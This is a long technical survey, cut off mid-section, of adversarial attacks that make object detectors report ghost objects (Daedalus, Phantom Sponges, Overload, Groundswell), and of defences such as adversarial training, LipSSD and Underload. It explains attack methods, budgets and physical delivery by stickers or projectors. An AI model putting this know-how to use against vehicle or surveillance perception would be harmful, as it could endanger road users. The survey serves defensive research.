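# Defences for object detectors against adversarial ghost objects: robust training, detection of spurious objects, and limits on processing

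## How detectors come to report objects that are not there

An object detector is a program that takes an image and returns a list of the objects in it. Each entry gives a class such as "car" or "person", a rectangle around the object (its bounding box) and a confidence score. Self-driving cars, warehouse robots and surveillance cameras depend on detectors that are neural networks trained on large sets of labelled photographs.

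A small change to the image, computed by an attacker, can greatly change the output of these networks. This weakness is well known. An attacker can use it to make a real object vanish from the list of detections, to give it the wrong label, or to make the detector report a ghost object, which is an object that is not in the scene (many papers write "phantom object"). One ghost pedestrian can make a vehicle brake on an empty road, and thousands of ghosts in one frame can overload the software that processes the detections. Defenders have tried to train detectors that resist such images, to find and discard ghosts, to clean the image before it reaches the detector, and to limit how much work a set of detections can cause. Each of these defences acts at a particular point between the camera and the final list.

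### From image to list

Most research on floods of ghosts concerns YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a family of fast detectors that process the whole image in one pass of the network. A YOLO network divides the image into grids of different fineness. For each grid cell it proposes a few candidate boxes, from which the detector later removes duplicates. YOLOv3 uses grids of 13 by 13, 26 by 26 and 52 by 52 cells with three boxes per cell, which makes 10,647 candidate boxes (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019, *Daedalus*). YOLOv5 proposes 25,200 for images of 640 by 640 pixels (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *Overload*). These numbers don't depend on what the image shows.

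Each candidate box has an objectness score, which measures how likely the box is to contain an object, and a set of class scores, which measure how likely that object is to belong to each class. The detector multiplies the objectness score by the highest class score to get the box's confidence, and drops every box whose confidence is below a threshold, usually 0.25. About a hundred boxes remain on an ordinary street image.

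A detector tends to produce a cluster of boxes for a single object, such as a car, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. NMS keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes every box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeats this with the best remaining box until none is left. It measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, and the limit is commonly 0.45. For example, two squares of 100 pixels a side, one shifted sideways by 25 pixels, share 7,500 square pixels and together cover 12,500. Their IoU is 0.6, so if both had the same class, NMS would delete the one with lower confidence.

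The network performs the same number of calculations for every image of a given size, as Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Phantom Sponges*, but the work of NMS depends on what is in the image. In the worst case, n boxes enter and none of them overlap. NMS then compares the first box with n − 1 others, the next with n − 2, and so on, for a total of n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. The cost is therefore quadratic, as Chen and colleagues derive. Shapira and colleagues call it factorial, but the comparisons from each round are added, not multiplied. Some detectors do not use NMS. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, give the example of DETR, a transformer-based model that outputs its final boxes directly.

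In a vehicle, the list of detections usually goes on to a tracker, which follows each object from frame to frame. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the tracker predicts where each object it is already tracking should now be and matches the new detections to those predictions. It starts a new track for any detection that matches nothing and drops a track that has gone unmatched for a set number of frames. With M tracks and N detections, the matching table has M × N entries, so ghosts that survive NMS also add to the tracker's computation. An attack called SlowTrack targets this stage.

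### How an attacker computes the change

A perturbation is the change an attacker makes to an image's pixels, and the perturbation budget is the largest change allowed. Many papers set the budget per pixel, so that a budget of 8/255 lets each colour value change by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. Much of the work on floods instead limits the total change over the whole image, measured as the square root of the summed squares. Shapira and colleagues use a total of 70 in their strongest attacks. If that change were spread evenly over a 640 by 640 pixel colour image with values between 0 and 1, each value would change by about 16/255.

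Random noise of the same size does not work; when Shapira and colleagues tried it, NMS ran slightly faster than before. The attacker has to compute the perturbation, and the standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD uses a loss, a number that falls as the detector's output approaches what the attacker wants. The attacker calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the loss, moves all the pixels a short step in the direction that lowers it, shrinks the total change if it exceeds the allowed size, and repeats.

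An attacker can run this procedure on a single image or on many images at once. Using many images produces a universal perturbation, a fixed pattern that also works on images not used to compute it. Universal patterns matter for video, where there is no time to compute a new one for each frame. A patch confines the change to one area but allows any colours there, so the attacker can print it and place it in the scene. The attacker can also project the pattern onto a road or a wall. Printed and projected patterns have to keep working when the lighting and viewing angle change. Nguyen and colleagues describe the common remedy, which is to simulate many such changes and optimise the average result.

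### One believable ghost, or thousands

An appearing attack makes a detector report one or a few chosen ghost objects, so that the system acts on them. Chen and colleagues give the example of an attack that Mingjun Yin and colleagues published in 2022, which creates an object of one specific type and so leads the detector to an unexpected decision. Yin and colleagues also designed it to evade context consistency checks, which test whether an object fits the rest of the image. To change a decision, a ghost has to look real, with a plausible place and size, and it has to persist. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attack on the detector may need to succeed more than 98 percent of the time to change the tracker's output.

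A count-inflating attack, which most papers call a latency attack, produces very many ghost objects, usually to slow the system down. The ghosts do not have to be believable, and can be thousands of tiny "cars" in the sky. Security researchers class an appearing attack as a violation of integrity (the output is wrong) and a count-inflating attack as a violation of availability (the output comes late or uses too many resources). Both work in largely the same way, by raising the scores of boxes that the detector ought to reject. Chen and colleagues accordingly describe their count-inflating attack as a variant of the appearing attack with a fundamentally different purpose.

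### Where the floods came from

The idea of flooding a detector developed between 2019 and 2023. Wang and colleagues, the first of the groups discussed here, wanted to ruin the output with false detections rather than delay the detector, so their ghosts had to survive NMS. Daedalus therefore pushes the confidence of the boxes towards 1 and their area towards zero, because very small boxes rarely overlap and NMS then has nothing to delete. Wang and colleagues also tried minimising the overlap of every pair directly, but shrinking the boxes was faster (about 1,340 seconds per image against 2,380) and succeeded more often. At high attack strength, 99.9 percent of the reported boxes were false, and mean average precision, the standard accuracy score for detectors, fell to zero. They also printed the pattern on posters and used them against a detector in an indoor scene. Those posters also cause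 floods, so they do not count as an appearing attack.

Phantom Sponges used the flood of ghost objects to increase processing time. Its name alludes to "sponge examples", inputs that other researchers had designed to use up energy and computation. Shapira and colleagues compute one universal perturbation by minimising a loss with three parts. The first raises the confidence of rejected boxes only as far as the threshold, so that the optimisation concentrates on boxes still below it. The second shrinks the boxes. The third preserves the real detections by lowering the loss for each object reported in the clean image that still has a box in the same place in the attacked one. Someone who monitors only whether the real objects are still detected may therefore miss the attack.

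Adding more false candidates conflicts with preserving the real objects. At a budget of 70, with no weight on preserving real objects, about 19,200 candidates reached NMS and the detector still found 18 percent of the real objects. At a budget of 30, with some weight on preserving them, 9,000 candidates reached NMS and the detector found 77 percent. On driving videos, the strong version raised the processing time per frame from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds, which lowered the rate from about 40 frames a second to about 16.

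In Overload, Chen and colleagues tested which of these ingredients slows processing. They fed NMS synthetic boxes and found that the number of input boxes could raise its running time up to 20-fold, while the number of output boxes changed it about 2-fold. They therefore dropped the terms for overlap and area and raised only confidence. They also added spatial attention, which divides the image into a grid and focuses the attack on cells with room for more boxes. On a Jetson NX, a small computer for use inside devices, the attack raised the median processing time of YOLOv5s, a small YOLOv5 model, from 16.4 to 217.8 ms over 1,000 images. More than 90 percent of the images produced over 20,000 candidates.

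Shapira and colleagues, by contrast, had reported that small boxes lengthen NMS even when the number of candidates is similar. The timings that Chen and colleagues took on real attack images favour their own view. The median was 245 ms when NMS was set to delete no boxes and 200 ms when any overlap led to deletion, and part of that gap comes from a difference in the number of candidates. Small boxes are still useful to an attacker who wants the ghosts to remain after NMS and add work to later processing steps.

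The three papers mainly used YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and YOLOv5. Later versions propose fewer boxes. YOLOv8 can produce at most 8,400 at the same image size, and Overload reached a median of 8,313.

### Far more work, somewhat more delay

*Investigating Stealthy Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Object Detection Systems*, by Xia, Gao and Shi, presents a recent attack called Groundswell, which shows how the number of ghosts relates to the delay they cause. Like Phantom Sponges, it is a universal perturbation that adds ghosts and tries to spare the real objects, but it uses a simpler method to spare them. In 2,000 driving images, a middle band with 30 percent of the image area held over 71 percent of the objects. The attack leaves such a band untouched and perturbs only the areas above and below it, mostly sky and road. The attacker sets a target for the share of real objects to protect, which determines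 the width of the band. The timings below come from an RTX 3090, a desktop graphics card.

| Detector | Image | Candidates entering NMS | NMS time (ms) | Total time (ms) | Real objects still detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | clean | 101 | 1.7 | 15.2 | 100% |
| YOLOv5s | attacked, target 0% | 19,000 | 30.7 | 41.4 | 18.1% |
| YOLOv5s | attacked, target 40% | 17,300 | 23.8 | 38.4 | 38.2% |
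| YOLOv5s | attacked, target 80% | 13,000 | 11.6 | 24.0 | 64.3% |
| YOLOv8s | clean | 52 | 1.5 | 12.8 | 100% |
| YOLOv8s | attacked, target 0% | 6,400 | 5.2 | 18.2 | 21.2% |
| YOLOv11s | clean | 50 | 1.6 | 15.3 | 100% |
| YOLOv11s | attacked, target 0% | 7,500 | 6.4 | 20.9 | 8.7% |

Take the first two rows. With 101 candidates there are 101 × 100 / 2 = 5,050 possible pairs to compare. With 19,000 there are about 180 million, some 36,000 times as many. Yet NMS takes only 18 times as long, and the whole process from image to list 2.7 times as long. (Xia and colleagues write of a more than 300-fold rise in candidates and a rise of about 250 percent in time. As Gu and colleagues note, the table supports 188-fold and 2.7-fold.)

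Part of the explanation is that most of the clean 15.2 ms goes to the network, which does the same calculations whether or not ghosts are present. A larger part is how the running time of NMS grows. With few boxes, that time is almost entirely fixed overhead, such as starting routines on the graphics processor. Chen and colleagues model it as constant up to some number of boxes and growing with the square of the number beyond that. The hardware determines both the constant and the turning point. The Groundswell figures fit this model. The clean image works out at about 340 nanoseconds per possible pair and the attacked one at about 0.17 nanoseconds, because a graphics processor does many comparisons in parallel once it has enough of them.

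The same flood therefore causes very different delays on different machines. When every image was attacked, Chen and colleagues measured a rise from 16 to 54 ms on an A100, a data-centre processor, and from 23 to 230 ms on the Jetson. A slowdown multiple is of little use to a defender unless the hardware is also given. Small differences call for some caution too, because the time spent outside NMS in the four YOLOv5s rows varies between 10.7 and 14.6 ms with no clear relation to the attack.

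Whether 41.4 ms is too late depends on the vehicle. Xia and colleagues adopt a 30 ms limit for highly automated driving, which only the two more aggressive settings exceed. Gu and colleagues object that no single deadline applies, because the acceptable delay varies with speed, braking distance and control system design.

The last column may matter more than the timings. In the most aggressive setting, the detector still finds only 18 percent of the objects it found in the clean image. A faster processor would remove the delay but would not recover the missing objects. An attack meant to cause delay therefore also acts as an integrity attack, unless the attacker accepts a weaker flood of ghost objects. With the target at 80 percent, 64 percent of the real objects survive, but the total time is 24.0 ms.

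### What the attacker must know, and how the pattern arrives

To use PGD, an attacker needs access to the detector's inner workings, known as white-box access, to calculate how the output responds to each pixel. In a black-box attack the adversary sees only the final output, and gray-box attacks lie in between. Daedalus, Phantom Sponges, Overload and Groundswell all use white-box access to compute their patterns. Attackers can plausibly get this access because many developers download a public model and use it unchanged. Wang and colleagues examined 1,696 object-detection projects on GitHub and found that 1,561 used one of seven models.

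The attacker has to optimise the pattern for the right model. A Phantom Sponges pattern computed for YOLOv5s left only 10 candidates on YOLOv3 and 5 on YOLOv4, so it flooded neither. Shapira and colleagues then optimised one pattern against all three versions together, which yielded between 11,800 and 14,500 candidates on each. This works only for models included in the optimisation. Chen and colleagues likewise saw no transfer between different sizes of YOLOv5.

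Ghosts are especially hard to produce without inside knowledge of the detector. The detector discards low-confidence boxes internally, so an outsider cannot tell how close a trial ghost came to the confidence threshold. In *Steal Now and Attack Later*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) work around this by collecting pictures of real objects in advance, adding them to the target image and then reducing the visible change. They report success against several common detectors and Google's commercial vision service, at an average cost below one dollar per attack. They counted ghosts but did not measure delay.

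The pattern also has to reach the detector. The simplest experiments edit the image file, which in practice would require access to the data between camera and detector. For Groundswell, Xia and colleagues propose a sticker on the camera lens or a projector in front of the vehicle. But all their tests were digital, and according to the notes to their published code, the patterns are not optimised for physical use. One test suggests that physical use may be difficult. Darkening the images by a fifth of the brightness range cut the number of candidates from about 15,500 to 6,100, although a pattern optimised over varied brightness still produced 9,600. Other groups have used real projectors, in attacks named DetStorm and SlowPerception. Gu and colleagues also list an attack that causes floods by flipping bits of the detector's parameters in memory, which image cleaning would not prevent because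 the image is unaltered.

A defence needs to be tested separately against a single believable ghost and against thousands of crude ones. A filter that catches 99 percent of ghosts would cut a flood of 19,000 to 190, which NMS handles easily, but an attacker with one believable ghost needs only that one to get through. A defence must also be judged by how many real objects it makes the detector miss, since a detector that reports nothing has no ghosts. Shapira and colleagues considered a simple limit on the number of boxes that enter NMS, as did Overload, and both warned that it could make the detector miss real objects.

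## Training detectors on attacked images

The most direct defence against ghost objects is a detector that does not report them, because then no later step has to find and discard them. Developers usually build one by adversarial training, in which they attack the training images and train the network to give the correct list of objects anyway.

Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), in *IPG*, argue that robust training is practical because the trained network runs as fast as an ordinary one, while defences that certify the output, or that find and remove an attacked area, add computation to every frame. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, found that one certified defence, which runs the detector on many masked copies of each image, took almost 97 times as long as the detector alone, whereas adversarial training added no time. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial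 Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, consider adversarial training the defence with the greatest potential to protect a detector against many attacks at once. However, it takes longer than ordinary training and lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and researchers disagree about how well it protects against attacks that the training did not include.

### A minimum over a maximum

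Ordinary training adjusts the weights of a network to lower a loss, which here measures how far the reported objects are from the true ones. Adversarial training does the same for the worst image an attacker could make within the perturbation budget. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, set out the standard objective, which in slightly simplified form is:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L(D_θ(x + δ), y) ]

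Here x is a training image, y the list of objects really in it, D_θ the detector with weights θ, δ the attacker's change, ε the budget and L the loss. The maximum inside the brackets represents the attacker, who searches for the change that makes the detector most wrong while the weights stay fixed, usually with a few steps of PGD. The minimum outside represents the defender, who adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked image while the labels stay the same. Changing the weights makes the old attack out of date, so the developer has to compute a new one at every training step. A ten-step attack adds ten forward and backward passes to the one that ordinary training needs, so training takes about eleven times the computation.

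PGD finds only an approximate maximum of the loss, and it searches only for errors that increase that loss. For ghosts, the second limit matters more. The list y contains no ghosts, so reporting one should increase the loss, but the amount depends on how the developer defines it.

### Three losses in one detector

An image classifier gives one label per image and has one loss. A detector must also predict where each object is and whether there is an object, and Winter and colleagues divide its loss into three corresponding parts. The classification loss penalises wrong labels and the localisation loss penalises misplaced boxes, but both count only boxes that match a real object. The objectness loss counts every candidate box, including the thousands that should be empty, so a ghost raises only the objectness loss in a detector built this way.

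An empty box with objectness o adds −ln(1 − o) to this loss, which is 0.01 when o is 0.01 and 0.29 when o is 0.25. If an attack raises 10,000 empty boxes to 0.25, together they add about 2,900, while a real object whose objectness falls to 0.01 adds only 4.6. Creating many ghosts is therefore a very effective way to raise a summed objectness loss, although developers often average or reweight the terms, which reduces the disparity. Much of the research on robust training uses SSD (Single Shot MultiBox Detector), an older fast detector without a separate objectness score. SSD treats "background" as one more class, so ghosts raise its classification loss instead.

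A detector's classification and localisation losses can also work against each other. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, Zhang and Wang (2019) compared the gradients of the two losses at each pixel and found that they differed in size and only partly agreed in direction. A change that makes the labels worse may therefore make the boxes better, so an attack on the sum of the losses wastes some of its perturbation budget. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021) saw the effect in training in *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning*, where training on attacks against the total loss worked about as well as training on attacks against the classification loss alone, or worse.

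### From MTD to RobustDet

Zhang and Wang's defence, which later papers call MTD, computes two attacks on each training image, one against the classification loss and one against the localisation loss. It then trains the detector on whichever attacked image causes the higher total loss. Neither attack is designed to create objects, but ghosts can arise as a by-product. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, ran 40 steps of PGD against the summed classification and localisation losses of Faster R-CNN. On the attacked images, Faster R-CNN predicted far more objects than a related segmentation model did, especially riders and motorcycles.

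Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, dealt with a different imbalance. In a street image with ten cars and one pedestrian, the cars contribute most of the loss, so the attack concentrates on them and the detector learns little about resisting attacks on pedestrians. Their method, CWAT, balances the loss across classes when it computes the attack. It also clips each part of the loss at a fixed maximum, because a single term could otherwise grow without limit and dominate the rest. They designed the attack to change the results for all the objects in an image rather than to add objects that are absent.

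Choi and Tian (2022) defended YOLO detectors in driving scenes with adversarial training aimed at objectness. In principle this suits ghosts, because the objectness score also applies to boxes that contain no object. But an attacker can either raise the score of an empty box or lower the score of a real object, and training on attacks that hide objects does not teach a detector to reject ghosts.

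RobustDet, which Dong, Wei and Lin (2022) presented in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, changes the network as well as the training. A small added module estimates whether an image looks attacked, and the convolutions, the filters that extract features from the image, adapt accordingly. This is meant to stop clean and attacked images from competing for the same features. They compared RobustDet with MTD on images attacked through the classification or the localisation loss, and found that the attacks affected the robust detectors' labels more than their boxes, which stayed roughly in place. Robust training had also greatly lowered accuracy on clean images. Winter and colleagues cite later research that found the added module useful mainly against strong perturbations.

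### What mean average precision hides

Nearly all results in this field are in mAP50, the mean average precision at an overlap of 50 percent. To compute average precision for one class, the evaluator sorts all detections by confidence and works down the list, calculating recall (the share of real objects found so far) and precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) at each step. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over the classes.

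Suppose a detector finds all ten real cars in a test set with a score of 0.9 each and also reports 100 ghost cars with a score of 0.3 each. When the detections are sorted by score, the real cars come first, so recall reaches 100 percent before any ghost lowers precision. The ghosts cannot add recall, so average precision is still 1.0. But a vehicle that acts on every detection above the usual threshold of 0.25 receives 110 detections, of which 10 are real, so precision at that threshold is 9 percent.

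If the same 100 ghosts score 0.95, they rank above the real cars and average precision falls to about 0.09. Ghosts that rank below the real objects can leave average precision unchanged, however many there are. This explains why Daedalus, whose ghosts have a confidence near 1, brings mAP to zero, while Phantom Sponges, whose ghosts only reach the confidence threshold, need not lower mAP much.

Winter and colleagues add two measures, but neither solves this problem. One is average precision with all classes merged, which does not penalise low-ranked ghosts for the same reason. The other is the share of real objects that the detector finds and labels correctly, which does not count ghosts at all. A test of a defence against ghosts needs to report the number of false objects per image at the threshold the system uses in operation, along with the share of real objects still found. For floods,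 it also needs to report the number of candidates that enter NMS.

### A comparison of training attacks

In February 2026 Winter and colleagues published the broadest comparison so far of which attacks make good training material. They took YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN models trained on the large COCO image collection and trained them further on attacked images from the smaller Pascal VOC collection. Two of their attacks, CAA and EBAD, change labels. OSFD disrupts the network's internal features, which makes objects vanish, appear or change class without targeting any one of these outcomes. Phantom Sponges is the only attack designed to create objects. The table gives mAP50 for YOLOv3.

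| Trained further on | Clean | EBAD, strong | OSFD | Phantom Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 75.8 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
| CAA | 72.2 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 66.8 |
| EBAD, strong | 68.7 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |
| Phantom Sponges | 74.1 | 36.2 | 27.3 | 73.0 |

Winter and colleagues recommend mixing strong attacks with different aims. Training on a mixture of OSFD and EBAD works almost as well against each attack as training on that attack alone, and it lowers mAP on clean images by less than three points. They advise against adding clean images to the training set. When only a quarter of the training images carried the CAA attack, mAP against OSFD fell from 53.0 to 23.0, while mAP on clean images rose by about two points.

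In the ghost column, training on other attacks raises mAP under Phantom Sponges by 0.8 to 3.5 points, and only training on Phantom Sponges itself brings mAP close to its level on clean images. Even that result may mean little, because Phantom Sponges is a single fixed pattern that the detector may have learned to ignore.

It is also unclear how many ghosts the attack created in the new benchmark. At the same nominal budget, the attack by Shapira and colleagues had produced about 19,200 candidates, and only 18 percent of the real objects survived. In the benchmark, the undefended YOLOv3 still found and correctly labelled 76.0 percent of the objects, against 85.8 percent on clean images. The 18 and 76.0 percent figures are measured differently, but the gap is large. The pattern may not have suited the version of YOLOv3 being tested. Winter and colleagues found such a mismatch with TOG, an older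 family of attacks. Its object-creating version lowered mAP from 78.7 to 37.1 on TOG's own implementation of YOLOv3, but only from 75.8 to 68.2 on the one used in the benchmark. Alternatively, the attack may have created many ghosts without lowering mAP much. Winter and colleagues give no ghost counts that would show which explanation is right.

For every result in the table, Winter and colleagues tested the retrained detectors against the same attacks as before, and seem not to have recomputed the attacks for the new weights. An attacker who did so would probably do better. Further training on clean images, which is not a defence, raised mAP against a weak version of EBAD from 22.0 to 48.7. Winter and colleagues attribute this gain to training images that resemble the test images more closely, but using attacks computed for the old weights would have the same effect.

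### A detector that cannot change its answer quickly

LipSSD, which Lébé and colleagues published in July 2026, makes SSD more robust without any attacked images. It limits the network's Lipschitz constant, the number L for which

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ L × ‖δ‖

holds for every image x and every change δ. If L is small, a small change to the image can cause only a small change in the output g. The constant of a whole network is at most the product of the constants of its layers, so Lébé and colleagues rebuild almost every layer to have a constant of 1. For a convolution this means that the largest singular value, the greatest factor by which the layer can stretch its input, must not exceed 1. They keep the other singular values close to 1 too, because otherwise the training signal fades as it passes back through the layers. The part of the network that places the boxes stays unconstrained.

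The bound should restrict floods of ghosts more than single ghosts. If the class scores of all boxes together have the constant L, an attack of size ε can move them by at most L × ε, measured as the square root of the summed squares. Raising one score by an amount a is a change of size a, and raising 10,000 scores by a is a change of size 100 × a, so each box in a flood of 10,000 can rise only a hundredth as far as a single ghost could. Whether that keeps the boxes below the threshold depends on how far below it they start, and could only be tested by counting ghosts.

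Lébé and colleagues tested detectors against the object-creating version of TOG and reported the results in mAP50. On Pascal VOC, with a total budget of 3, the attack reduced standard SSD from 78.7 to 1.9 and LipSSD from 56.6 to 41.4. LipSSD scored 22 points lower than SSD on clean images, which is a severe loss. A less constrained version, SLipSSD, scored 65.1 on clean images but only 24.1 under attack. On KITTI, a collection of driving images with three classes, SLipSSD scored about the same as SSD on clean images (80.0 against 79.8) and much higher under attack (66.5 against 21.1). Training takes about twice as long as for a standard SSD, but the finished detector runs at the same speed.

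The budgets in these tests are small. A total budget of 3, spread evenly over a colour image of 300 by 300 pixels, changes each value by about 1.5/255. On KITTI, with images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and a total budget of 1, the change is about 0.14/255. By the same measure, the strongest Phantom Sponges attacks reach about 16/255, more than a hundred times the KITTI figure.

### Training against hidden objects

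Much recent work on robust training concerns the opposite problem, in which an attacker hides a real object. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for detectors that look for cars from above, where an attacker might put a printed patch on a car roof. Adversarial training gave unstable and poor results on the training set of only 780 images, so ARMOR computes no attacks during training. It pastes patches of random pixels onto the cars so that the detector learns to recognise a car with a patch on it. It also blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes so that the detector relies on the car and not on its surroundings.

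The average confidence on real cars was 0.92 on clean images. Against a patch optimised for each defended detector, it was 0.62 with ARMOR and between 0.14 and 0.30 with the other defences. The tests did not include created objects, and average confidence on real cars does not measure whether a detector reports objects that aren't there.

After the training phase with blacked-out backgrounds, average confidence under attack rose from 0.25 to 0.59, but average precision on clean images fell from 1.00 to 0.64, and Wang, Lau and colleagues found many false detections. Everything visible in that phase belonged to a car, so the detector had begun to treat any visible region as a car. A final phase that mixed in complete images brought average precision back to 1.00. Training a detector to miss fewer objects can thus make it report more objects that aren't there, even without an attacker. All of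 ARMOR's training patches lie on cars, so the detector never trains on a patch on an empty road.

### Attacks that the training left out

The main objection to robust training is that it protects only against attacks like those in the training set. Lee and colleagues, who favour the approach, concede that a detector may resist only the kinds of patches it has seen, in the positions where it has seen them. In August 2026 Wu and colleagues published some of the clearest evidence for this. They trained YOLO detectors on attacked objects of a single class to compare them with their own defence, AdROD. AdROD randomly generates a varied set of detectors and, in one mode, also tracks objects over several frames.

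Training the detector on attacked stop signs reduced the share of successful attacks on stop signs from between 38 and 85 percent to between 9 and 19 percent, depending on the patch. The trained detector gave almost no protection for people. Rectangular patches succeeded 68 percent of the time against it and 69 percent against an undefended detector, while square patches succeeded more often against the trained detector (65 percent) than the undefended one (59 percent). The protection for cars was in between, with 50 to 61 percent of attacks succeeding against the trained detector, compared with 87 to 91 percent against the undefended one.

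The type of pattern also mattered. When Wu and colleagues laid semi-transparent patterns over whole stop signs, the detector trained on solid stop-sign patches gave less protection than AdROD at opacities up to 0.3. All of these attacks hide or mislabel real objects. Wu and colleagues state that AdROD does not address fabricated objects, such as phantom signs, which would require checking whether an object exists or fits its context.

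Lébé and colleagues gave the best reply in an experiment that combined MTD with their own design. They trained SSD and SLipSSD only on attacks against the classification and localisation losses, then tested them on those attacks and four others. The four were DAG, an early attack that changes labels, and the three versions of TOG that create, hide and mislabel objects. The table gives mAP50 on Pascal VOC at a total budget of 5.

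| Attack | In training? | SSD | SSD with MTD | SLipSSD with MTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | – | 78.7 | 64.1 | 61.2 |
| Classification loss | yes | 0.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 |
| Localisation loss | yes | 1.7 | 33.3 | 31.9 |
| DAG | no | 0.0 | 15.1 | 20.3 |
| Created objects | no | 0.7 | 32.6 | 36.2 |
| Hidden objects | no | 0.9 | 33.1 | 34.7 |
| Mislabelled objects | no | 0.5 | 38.4 | 53.7 |

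MTD's training included no attack designed to create objects, yet it raised mAP under such an attack from 0.7 to 32.6. Robustness therefore transfers to some attacks outside the training set. Adding the Lipschitz limit improves robustness further against all four attacks outside the training set and reduces it slightly against the two in it, as one would expect of a method not fitted to any particular attack. Without MTD, SLipSSD reached only 8.3 mAP under the object-creating attack at this budget, so its design does not replace adversarial training.

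These results are largely consistent with those of Wu and colleagues, because MTD attacks whole images and all the classes in them, whereas the stop-sign detector was trained on patches on one kind of object. A detector trained on broader attacks learns more that can transfer. The same reasoning underlies the mixtures of Winter and colleagues and IPG, Lee and colleagues' method for producing varied training patches quickly. IPG made 25 patches in 113 hours, while the usual method took 49 hours to make one. The IPG patches were somewhat weaker, with a success rate of 60 percent compared with 67 percent, and all were designed to hide objects.

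Broad adversarial training probably helps against a single believable ghost, although a score of 32.6 leaves many errors. The evidence that it helps against floods of ghosts is weaker. The created objects in the test by Lébé and colleagues ranked high enough to ruin an undefended detector's mAP, but the ghosts in a count-inflating attack can score just above the threshold, where they barely affect mAP. A budget of 5 on these images also comes to only about 2.5/255 per value, less than a sixth of what the strongest Phantom Sponges attacks use. Underload, another defence, trains detectors specifically against floods.

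## Training detectors against floods of ghost objects

Underload trains a detector so that few ghost boxes reach NMS. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Can't Slow Me Down* (2025), describe it as the first defence built specifically against attacks that inflate the number of boxes. They argue that a fixed limit on the number of boxes is hard to choose, because a high limit lets ghosts through and a low one discards real objects in a crowd or in dense traffic. Replacing NMS would mean changing software on devices already in use. They therefore change only the network's weights, by adversarial training, and use a model of the device's speed to decide how many boxes an attack may still produce.

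### How many boxes a device can process in time

Wang, Wang and colleagues first measured which steps of NMS took the most time. In the implementation they profiled, the graphics processor sorts the boxes and computes their overlaps, and the main processor then deletes the duplicates, so data on every candidate box has to move between the two. The overlap calculations were the bottleneck on two small Jetson computers, but on desktop graphics cards, which have more cores for them, copying data between the processors took most of the time.

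Their time model has one term for each kind of work. For C candidate boxes,

NMS time = αC²/S + βC/B

where S is the speed at which the graphics processor computes overlaps, B is the bandwidth between the two processors, and α and β are scaling factors. A detector that has to process 30 frames a second has 33.3 ms for each. Subtracting the time the network needs leaves some spare time R for NMS. With a = α/S and b = β/B, the largest number of boxes the device can process in time satisfies

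aC² + bC = R

and the positive solution of this quadratic equation is

C = (−b + √(b² + 4aR)) / (2a)

For example, suppose a is 0.0000001 ms, b is 0.001 ms and R is 20 ms. Then b² is 0.000001 and 4aR is 0.000008, so the square root of their sum is 0.003 and C is (0.003 − 0.001) / 0.0000002 = 10,000. With 10,000 boxes, the overlaps take 10 ms and the copying takes 10 ms, which add up to R.

On such a device, a flood could make YOLOv5 miss its deadline, because it proposes 25,200 boxes, but not YOLOv8, which proposes at most 8,400. The two terms also determine how much a faster network would help. Doubling the spare time doubles the limit if copying takes nearly all of that time, but raises it by only 41 percent if the overlap calculations do.

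The published formula is different. In the same notation it reads

C < (1/(2a)) × √(b² − 4aR)

The formula has a minus sign under the root where there should be a plus, and it lacks the −b in front. With the numbers above, it requires the square root of a negative number and so gives no limit. Where it does give a limit, the limit falls as the spare time grows, when it should rise. The error is in the preprint of *Underload* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) and remains in the conference version, in both the main text and the training algorithm. It is probably a mistake in the write-up, since the experiments could hardly have used a formula that fails whenever a device has much spare time. But neither version gives the constants or the resulting limit for any device, so readers cannot check this.

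A second weakness is that the limit applies to the average number of boxes, so single frames can exceed it. If half the attacked frames produce 1,000 boxes and the other half 18,000, the average is 9,500, which is below the limit of 10,000. But under the same time model, NMS takes about 50 ms on each frame with 18,000 boxes, and only 20 ms are available. A vehicle that has to process every frame on time would need a limit on the number of boxes in each frame.

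### A stand-in for the attackers' losses

Adversarial training needs an attack to train on, and each flood attack has its own loss. Underload attacks by increasing the detector's own objectness loss, which is higher when empty boxes get high scores, instead of copying any of the flood attacks.

Wang, Wang and colleagues tested whether the objectness loss is a fair substitute for the loss from Overload. They attacked about 500 Pascal VOC images, once to raise the objectness loss and once with the Overload loss, and compared the detector's outputs using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was between about 0.875 and 0.95. When they used the classification loss instead of the objectness loss, it was between 0 and 0.2.

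The substitute therefore has a very similar effect to Overload. The comparison did not cover Daedalus or Phantom Sponges, which also shrink the boxes. An attacker using the objectness loss has no reason to shrink them. YOLOv8 has no separate objectness score, because its class scores also indicate whether a box contains anything. Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that the approach still applies to YOLOv8, which they included in their tests.

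The objectness loss also rises when a real object's score falls, which was the problem with Choi and Tian's objectness-directed training. Underload restricts where the training attack may change the image, to steer it towards creating ghosts.

### Leaving the real objects unperturbed

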